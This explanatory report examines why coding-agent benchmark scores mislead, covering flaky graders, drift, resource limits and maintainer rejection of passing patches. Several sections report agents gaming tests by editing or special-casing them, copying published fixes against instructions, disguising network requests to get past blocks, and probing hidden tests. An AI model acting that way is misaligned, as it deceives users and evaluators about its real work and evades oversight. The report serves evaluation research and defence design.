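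The two figures also measure different things. Aggarwal and Hu's 23% is the share of tasks whose tests could reject some correct fix, while METR's 3.7% is the share of issues where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge. Patches that passed the loosened tests make up about 35% of the top 30 agents' failures, which is a closer comparison for METR's figure. But the 35% is an upper bound, and it comes from stronger agents than some of those METR studied. Weaker agents write wrong code more often, so false rejects make up a smaller share of their failures.

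## When does the environment decide the grade?

A correct patch can fail even if the tests are fair. Its grade also depends on the machine, the packages installed on it, any websites the tests contact, and the code that turns test output into a verdict.

### Regrading the same patch

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) defines a flaky test as one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Graders usually require every test to pass, so one chance failure is enough to reject a correct patch. If a task has 120 independent tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch fails about 11% of its gradings (1 − 0.999^120).

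Scores also vary because agents write a different patch on each attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. Measuring how much of this variation comes from the grader requires grading the same patches repeatedly.

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded 1,929 old attempts at SWE-bench Verified, running each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. With four processors, only two patches, both for the same Sphinx task, got different grades across the three runs. Cutting the processor time changed the majority grade for only those two patches. The grader therefore seems to account for very little of the run-to-run variation, at least for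 the three Python projects in this sample.

The original grades were less stable. For 23 patches (1.2%), all six new grades differed from the original. Seven involved an Astropy task whose list of required tests had since changed. Nine involved Sphinx tests that need to fetch a web page, but Ding and colleagues graded offline.

The other seven were patches for one Django task, django-10097. The original grader had failed them, but they passed all 42 regradings on the first machine. A colleague then repeated the experiment on a second machine, where they failed all 42 with database errors like the original ones. Ding and colleagues didn't find the cause, but a grade can evidently be repeatable on one machine and still depend on that machine. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji, Abdin and colleagues, 2026) says that even the reference solution for the same task failed on the AI company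 Poolside's machines, because of an unrelated database error while the tests were shutting down.

Containers don't prevent this entirely, because they share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. In one task from the Rust library Tokio, a test expects an error when a connection drops at a certain moment. The kernel in Poolside's sandbox reported success instead, so the test failed before anyone had changed the code.

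### Packages and websites that change

Drift occurs when something a task relies on changes after the task's release. The tests for a Sphinx task in SWE-bench Verified, for example, use a page on w3.org, but the site now refuses their requests. Eight tasks from the Python library Requests contact httpbin.org, a public testing service that sometimes returns errors under heavy load. An evaluator may cause that load by running hundreds of attempts at once.

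Package versions can affect test results as much as websites can. In an experiment in *Yesterday's Code, Today's Dependencies* (2026), changing only the rule for choosing package versions, while keeping the same source code and PHP version, changed test pass rates by 7.1 percentage points. In *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), 36.8% of the Python projects that passed their tests in an old environment failed in a newer one, but the newer one also had a different version of Python.

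A container image freezes the packages inside it, but not anything the agent or the tests download later. Terminal-Bench 2.0 pinned its images to exact versions, but the release note for version 2.1 still listed nine tasks whose external dependencies had changed (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

### The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0

Version 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues sorted the defects into three kinds, and eight of the tasks had two kinds. The last column of the table averages the changes in pass rate they report for each task, leaving out those eight.

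| Defect | Repaired tasks affected | Tasks with only this defect | Average change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and tests disagree | 16 (57%) | 8 | +26 points |
| Drift | 12 (43%) | 8 | −5 points |
| Environment (mainly tight limits) | 8 (29%) | 4 | +5 points |

Most of the improvement came from fixing mismatches between the instructions and the tests. In one task, agents had to write a file that works as both a Python and a C program. The instructions allowed agents to compile the program in its folder, but the test required the folder to contain only the original file, so agents that left the compiled output there failed. The pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the repair.

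Repairing drift didn't help agents in the same way. Their pass rates fell on six of the eight tasks and rose on one, though most of the declines were small enough to be due to chance. For six of the eight tasks, the repair included the reference solution, which agents never see. Drift may affect reference solutions more than agents, because an agent can look for another version when a package disappears, while a fixed script breaks.

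The largest decline, from 53% to 37%, was on a task to fix a document's layout. A broken build had left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong work. Environment faults can therefore cause false accepts as well as false rejects.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The rankings stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Scores changed by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most and climbed three places, while the scores of the two weakest agents fell. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

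The environment can matter more for a particular agent. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had earlier adapted all 89 task environments to Claude Code, for example by installing a system tool that Claude Code crashed without. Z.ai reported that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. But they fitted the benchmark to one scaffold, and version 2.1 leaves out such changes so that every agent gets the same tasks.

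### Memory and processor limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores initially didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the memory that the task specified and killed it as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the limit briefly.

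Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the specification, prevented crashes but hardly affected the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so agents must have been solving tasks they couldn't solve before.

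One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some agents first install a large set of data-science packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they write any code. Others implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. Strict memory limits favour the second approach, although the first is reasonable on an ordinary computer.

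The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction with its other models but didn't test competitors' models rigorously.

Based on this evidence, Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard in mid-2026, for example, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1%, each with an error margin of about 2 points. These margins reflect only the variation within one set-up, so any difference between set-ups adds to the uncertainty.

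### Does speed belong in the measurement?

Time limits had a larger effect than memory. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI, Google's scaffold. The grader still checks whatever the agent has left on the machine when time runs out, and about 12% of timed-out attempts pass.

Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits to as much as 32 times the original for some of the agents. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, than with Terminal-Bench's own, Terminus-2. With the longest limits, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 mostly made the models slower, but someone looking only at the standard scores could conclude that it made them less capable.

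The small open models Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B solved more tasks as the time limits grew, but then levelled off below the stronger models.

Speed matters to users, who would rather wait ten minutes for a fix than five hours. But a fixed time limit is a poor way to measure it, because an agent that needs one more minute fails just like one that would never succeed. The limit also includes time the agent spends waiting for the model's servers. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because of traffic on those servers, though it hasn't measured the effect.

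A hard deadline makes sense when the job itself has one, such as restoring a crashed service. For other tasks, it seems better to set a generous limit and report time and cost next to the pass rate. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version, allows eight hours for every task, and the leading models rarely reach that limit. With so much time available, the pass rate alone doesn't reflect large differences in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) on its leaderboard run, and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

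### Faults in the grading code

SWE-bench's log parsers read each test's name and result from the same line. But for django-13710, Django prints one test's name on one line and its description and result on the next. The parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name, and it went into the task's pass-to-pass list.

The UTBoost study by Yu and colleagues introduced a parser that searches earlier lines for the test's name. It changed the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (54%) and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection. With the corrected lists, 79 patches that had passed on Verified and 64 that had passed on Lite turned out to be wrong. These numbers are small compared with the number of faulty lists, probably because a wrong name doesn't affect the grade as long as the parser produces the same one every time.

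Updating the grading code can make it incompatible with older logs. When Ding and colleagues gave 6,006 old logs to the current SWE-bench grader, it recognised none of them, because it requires two marker lines that the older harness didn't print. After they added the markers, every patch got the same grade as before.

Dan and colleagues found a different set of faults while preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, including graders that ran far more tests than they needed. In 253 Go tasks, the grader tested the whole project, and some runs hit memory or time limits before finishing. Testing only the relevant packages fixed this.

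Python tests failed for a similar reason. An add-on that runs tests in parallel chose the number of worker processes automatically and started up to 128 for small test files. The test runner crashed and reported that no tests had run, which a grader counts as a failure. Dan and colleagues limited the add-on to four workers on 239 tasks.

Stale cache files caused a less visible error. Python saves a compiled copy of each source file and normally checks the source's size and modification time to decide whether the copy is current. Some agents had used Git to set their changes aside and then restore them, which could leave a compiled copy of the old code that matched the new file in both size and time. When that happened, Python loaded the old code, and the grader tested the project without the agent's changes. The repaired grader deletes the compiled copies before running the tests. It also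 removes lock files left behind by interrupted Git commands.

In another 13 attempts, the scaffold had installed its own version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The agent rebuilt part of the project with that version. The grader used a different version and crashed when it tried to load the result, so these attempts counted as failures.

### Remedies and their costs

Pinning package versions and keeping local copies prevents most drift. Poolside stored the external dependencies of seven Terminal-Bench tasks on its own servers and ran its own copy of httpbin. For older projects, *TimeMachine-bench* uses a package index that hides everything released after a chosen date, so nobody has to work out each version by hand. Pins can also be wrong. The image for one Astropy task had a version of a packaging tool whose deprecation warning made the tests fail until Abadji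 and colleagues pinned an older version.

Storing only the packages that the reference solution needs creates a new kind of false reject, because other patches may need different packages. Ding and colleagues tested this on 11 Go tasks, chosen because their reference solutions changed a dependency. The reference solution passed every time, but 6 of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted failed. On one task, patches from three models used versions of a library that hadn't been stored. All six passed once the grader had the packages they needed. The tasks were chosen to expose this problem, so the result doesn't show how common it is. In a broader sample, none of 59 accepted Go patches failed when the only change was switching off the network.

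Rerunning the reference solution regularly is a quick way to find drift. Ding and colleagues' 11,574 gradings took 69 hours of container time, or about 21 seconds each, though Terminal-Bench tasks can take much longer. Buchanan and colleagues rely on this check because the cheaper AI models they tried as auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. But one successful run isn't enough. In another of Ding and colleagues' experiments, an intermittent crash made a reference solution fail one of three identical runs.

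Retrying failed gradings until they pass gives wrong patches more chances to pass. One patch that SWE-Bench Pro had graded as a failure passed one of nine gradings under the same conditions. Dan and colleagues use a fairer rule. If the grade from the agent's own container differs from the grade in a clean one, they grade the patch twice more in clean containers and take the majority of the three clean results.

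Resource limits need some headroom. When limits were too tight, Buchanan and colleagues raised them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests had used. Anthropic recommends specifying two numbers for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief peaks but not wide enough to change the score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this meant setting the higher limit at about three times the specification. Headroom costs money on every attempt, and finding the right amount requires running the benchmark at several settings.

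Publishing the resource limits takes almost no effort. Abadji and colleagues report giving every Terminal-Bench 2.0 task 32 processors, 48 GB of memory and three hours. They took most competitors' scores from the companies' own announcements, so readers can at least see that the comparison mixes different set-ups.

Changing the limits also makes old scores out of date. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate what evaluators must redo after an update. If the first number changes, they must rerun the agents. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved results, and if the third changes, the old grades still hold. Version 4.0 changed the agents' time and memory limits, so evaluators had to rerun them.

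## Can an agent pass without solving the task?

Some wrong patches pass even though the agent tried to solve the task. But an agent can also pass without working out a solution. It may remember the answer from training, find the published answer during the attempt, or satisfy the tests without completing the task.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts for cases where an agent passed without solving the task. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone.

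Most papers use "contamination" for answers in a model's training data. CAISI also uses "solution contamination" for answers that an agent finds during the attempt. The second kind can affect even a task that is newer than the model.

### Remembering the answer

SWE-bench's tasks come from popular public projects, so a model may have been trained on the fix, the discussion and the release notes. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the request doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1.

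OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 could see the reference solution and had 15 turns to draw out details. One judge model rated how much each response revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini recited parts of the request and the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so the probes show that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores.

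In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect by disguising the projects. They reworded the requests, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
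| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's score fell the most, partly because its 300 tasks were the ones with the strongest signs of memorization. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the request lowered them by at most 2 points.

A disguised project may be harder to understand, since `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's score was 17.27% (19 tasks) with or without the disguise, which supports the memory explanation. But if the score had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, so the check could have missed a smaller effect. The disguise may also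 have stopped the models from using their general familiarity with Django, which is useful in real work, rather than their memory of a particular fix.

Agents that rebuild existing programs may also rely on memory, because the source code is public. Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorized them. Models rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed to rebuild some that had them, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. Yang and colleagues had ProgramBench agents use a different programming language from the original, which should make recited code less useful. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose for all three GPT models, so the results are weak evidence about memory.

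### Finding the published fix

A model that doesn't remember a fix can often download it. On SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the passes had depended on access to the site. On the rest, the model could apparently write a working patch without it, though perhaps partly from memory.

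How often this happens varies widely between models and set-ups. In its older SWE-bench Verified logs, CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had used newer code to solve 2 of 498 tasks, and that none of the four other models had done so. In Dan and colleagues' runs with an open network, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites on 32 of 642 tasks and downloaded the task's own project on 25.

Yang and colleagues tested this by giving four models internet access on ProgramBench. They told the models not to look up the original program's source code or submit a wrapper around the program. Nine language-model judges, three from each of three developers, then read every transcript. An attempt counted as cheating if at least five judges found a violation.

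The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. Most violations were source code lookups. But for the three models with high rates, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. Yang and colleagues had also tried prohibiting specific behaviours one by one, but the stronger models found ways around the rules, such as getting the source through a package manager instead of GitHub. The researchers decided to cut off internet access altogether.

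Agents search for an existing fix even when there is none to find. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui blocked the network, removed all later versions from the project's history and let the agents only read files. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, usually after trying to solve the task and getting stuck. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copied project. No model searched for the fix in two of the simplest tasks, which were correcting an email address and adding a file type's standard label.

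The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was looking at installed packages while repairing a build system. Gui considers that ordinary engineering. Some of the other models' flagged actions may be just as innocent, because Gui also flags listing the machine's installed libraries. The study doesn't cover OpenAI's models. Gui believes that models learned to search in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the study didn't examine how the models were trained.

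### When is looking something up legitimate?

The ProgramBench judges often agreed on what an agent had done but not on whether it was allowed. While rebuilding a program called handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries stored on the machine. Five judges called this cheating. The other four pointed out that other people had written the libraries and that the agent had never seen handlr's own code. On another task, the same model read the original project's published documentation online, and the judges cleared it by five votes to four.

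Developers do both of these things every day. They also apply existing fixes, and someone who reports a bug is usually glad to hear that it is already fixed in a newer version. These actions can be good work on the job but still invalidate a measurement of an agent's ability to solve the task.

CAISI asks whether the information an agent uses would be available in the situation the test imitates. SWE-bench imitates a bug that nobody has fixed yet, so the agent may read a library's manual but not the later fix. Gui draws a similar line but makes two exceptions. Gui considers it normal practice to browse a project's whole history, even if the agent happens to find a later change. Gui also considers it honest to recall a fix from training, because the model already had that knowledge when the attempt began.

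The second exception makes sense when judging an agent's conduct. It doesn't help predict how the agent will do on a new bug, because a remembered fix is as uninformative as a downloaded one.

CAISI's question seems the best starting point, but it doesn't settle every case. On the FFmpeg task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wasn't sure whether it was allowed to download a library stored in the same place as FFmpeg's own source code. Only the task's author can decide cases like this, and the author has to state the decision in the prompt. Hamin and Edelman recommend clear rules in the prompt and, for each benchmark, rules that all evaluators share, so that their scores are comparable.

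### Satisfying the check

An agent can also write code that passes the tests but doesn't do the job. In one of CAISI's examples, a check inside a program failed when two lists overlapped. The request suggested removing the duplicates, but OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check. CAISI calls this "grader gaming", and many papers call it "reward hacking".

Shortcuts are hard to measure on ordinary tasks, because someone has to tell them from real solutions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the request. For the line counter, such a test would require the answer 3 for a file with two lines. An agent that follows the request fails, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut.

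They made two versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the first, one test expects a wrong result. In the second, two tests expect different results for the same input. Both the reference solution and an empty patch had to fail the tests. The agents could read and edit the tests, but the prompt told them to leave the tests unchanged, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the request. The table gives the share of tasks passed in the second version.

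| Model | Strict prompt | Looser prompt | Strict prompt and a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | Much smaller fall than for the others |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |

The last column shows results when agents could end an attempt by asking for human help. OpenAI's models took far fewer shortcuts with this option, which suggests that many of them came from having to keep submitting answers to a task the models couldn't solve. In the first version, with a single wrong test, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks.

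The wording of the prompt mattered even more on a set of 103 short programming problems. GPT-5 took shortcuts on 92% of them with one of the looser prompts and on 1% with the strictest.

Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that detected the test and handled it as a special case.

ImpossibleBench's rates come from tasks that an agent can't pass honestly, so they don't show how often ordinary passes are fake. Most benchmark tasks have a solution and hide the tests. In CAISI's logs of ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 by this kind of shortcut, and the reviewers found no cases from four other models. CAISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its search may have missed some cases.

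Measurements from 2026 differ widely, partly because they define gaming differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR has detected for any public model in one of its standard set-ups.

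In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping tables separately, and a hidden test would require both in one query. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was larger for weaker models and for larger programs, where it reached 100 percentage points in the worst case.

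The gap is better read as a measure of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the cause. Zhao and colleagues treat all of it as reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent did produce a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, but an agent can also create a gap by building each feature honestly and failing to make them work together. This may also explain why stronger models do better on SpecBench, although they generally took more shortcuts on ImpossibleBench. Stronger models make fewer honest mistakes, and such mistakes affect scores only on SpecBench.

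### Training can make models favour the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, so a model may learn to aim at passing the grader instead of achieving the user's goal. These aims are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the user wants. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their grader.

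Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on made-up memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
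|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership. The models' choices changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

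The percentages come from intermediate versions of o3, all from one training run and without safety training, so they don't describe the model OpenAI released. The experiment measured whose preferences a model tries to satisfy, not how often it games tests. The two appear to be linked, though, since the open model gpt-oss-120b became more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences after training that taught it to game tests. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models that had learned to override the tests in one environment later used a different trick on the HumanEval benchmark, writing code around the visible tests.

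### What each defence stops and misses

| Defence | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests, with the test files restored before grading | Edits to the tests and most code written for particular test values | Remembered or downloaded fixes |
| No network | Downloading the fix | Memory, and answers left on the machine |
| Scrubbed history | Reading the fix in the project's later versions | Copies online or elsewhere on the machine |
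| Grading in a clean container | Tampering outside the patch | Tampering inside the patch |
| Reading transcripts | Copying and tampering that the agent does openly | Memory, and shortcuts with a plausible excuse |

Hiding the tests cut the pass rate on ImpossibleBench almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from writing code that special-cases them. Hidden tests can leak if agents get feedback before the final grade. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

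Disconnecting the container doesn't fully cut off an agent's web access, because the scaffold may run web searches elsewhere. Dan and colleagues turn off those searches and allow connections only to the model's own server. In one run, Gemini disguised a request to a package server as traffic to the model, but the request was still blocked. The answer may also already be on the machine. CAISI once left the solution to a hacking challenge in a settings file, and agents found it.

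Blocking one route can push agents towards another. When some agents couldn't download a library they needed, they made a fake one outside the patch. These attempts passed in the agent's own container but failed in a clean one, which receives only the patch. A fake library inside the patch would be copied into the clean container too, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches. Grading in a clean container is harder for Terminal-Bench tasks, because the result that the grader has to check is often the machine itself.

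Reading transcripts is the most flexible defence, but there are far too many for people to read. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI searched them with language models. On ImpossibleBench, language-model reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts in short problems but only 42% to 65% in the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent kept an outdated setting it had been told to replace, and the reviewer accepted its explanation that this was for "backward compatibility".

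A transcript may not record the reason for an action. Højmark and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. The analysis found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled attempts, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

None of these defences prevents a model from using a fix it remembers. Using tasks newer than the model prevents this, but only until developers train the next model on data that includes the fixes.

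## What does a passing grade leave unjudged?

An agent can write a correct patch without taking shortcuts that developers would still reject. Suppose it repairs `countlines` with patch A but also rewrites the program's other functions in a style the project doesn't use. Both hidden tests pass because they only compare printed numbers. The tests also can't show whether the agent deleted unrelated files while it worked, or told the user it had checked something it never ran.

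### What maintainers turned down

The most direct evidence comes from METR's March 2026 study, which also found few false rejects. METR paid four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 agent patches. The study covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For its main comparison, METR used the 265 patches that had passed the tests and assumed that maintainers would have rejected the rest.

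The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub and accepted each one or requested changes. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had previously merged, and didn't reveal who had written which. The maintainers couldn't run tests or style checks, but they knew that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

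The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Most of the others were close, and on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Maintainer acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

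The adjustment rests on a sample of only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Repeating the calculation with those two rates gives a gap of very roughly 15 to 29 points. The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference may have as much to do with the reviewers as with the projects.

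Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, though more of its patches failed only on quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. Stronger tests could catch the functional errors, but not working code that is hard to maintain.

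The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so the study doesn't show a limit on what the models can do. All the models date from 2024 and 2025. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but that difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

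### The earlier study

METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 was much smaller, but agents had to produce a complete contribution, including tests and documentation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. It passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge.

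Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the main functionality wrong. Even so, METR estimated that a person could finish each one in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a typical task.

The earlier study's result of none out of four isn't comparable with the roughly one half in the later study. The earlier reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, knew that an agent had written the code, and didn't grade any human patches as a baseline. They also marked patches down for missing tests, which METR told the maintainers in 2026 to ignore. The earlier tasks were also larger, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample.

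Both studies used mature projects with high standards. Someone who needs a script for a single afternoon may not care about documentation, so the test result covers more of what matters to them.

### Programs that pass their tests and are unsafe

Functional tests mostly use inputs that a cooperative user would supply, so a program can pass them and still be vulnerable to inputs an attacker would choose. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs, written by the model Kimi-2.6, that reassemble network messages from fragments. All three passed every public test. Yet of the attacks that gave a conclusive result, 8 of 9 succeeded against each of two programs, and 6 of 7 succeeded against the third.

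The programs sorted the fragments by position and joined them without checking for overlaps, although the model's notes on the protocol included a rule about overlaps. The tests checked whether the program assembled messages correctly, but none required it to refuse a message. The same model was able to write the overlap check, because its programs in another set-up included it, and attacks on those programs succeeded 0, 2 and 0 times out of 9. Three programs are far too few to estimate how often passing code is unsafe, but they show that code can pass every test and still be unsafe.

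Trying to pass tests may make a model's code less secure. Attacks on MiniMax-2.5's web programs succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests, and 42% of the time when it had tests and passed them all. The suggested explanation is that the model introduced a new weakness while repairing code to pass the tests. This result comes from only one model, and the rate was 25% again in a third set-up, so the increase may be due to chance.

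A patch meant to fix a security flaw can pass the functional checks but leave a vulnerability in place or add one. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this a "silent failure". In one confirmed case, a program let attackers insert their own commands into a call to the system's command line. The agent added a length check and renamed some nearby variables but did not change the call.

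*SecProbe* (2026) looks at why such repairs fail. Often the agent blocks only one of several ways to reach the flaw, or it tightens input handling without correcting the rule about who may perform the operation. The agent's own tests can miss these failures because another check in the program may reject the test's request, making the repair look effective.

### Grading for mergeability: FrontierCode

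Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. The grader combines several methods.

| What the grader judges | How |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that they fit together |
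| Existing features, build and style rules | Commands that must end with exit code zero |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the old code |
| Scope | Limits on which files and how many lines the agent changes, plus a language model for finer limits |
| Code quality | A language model reads the patch and scores it against written instructions |

Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. An average score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45% of the patches. Cognition reports a separate pass rate, which counts the patches that clear every blocker.

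One task, from the C++ tool jsonschema, is to send every warning through a new function called `LOG_WARNING()`. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text, but if a developer later changes where the function sends its output, the warning will be split. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

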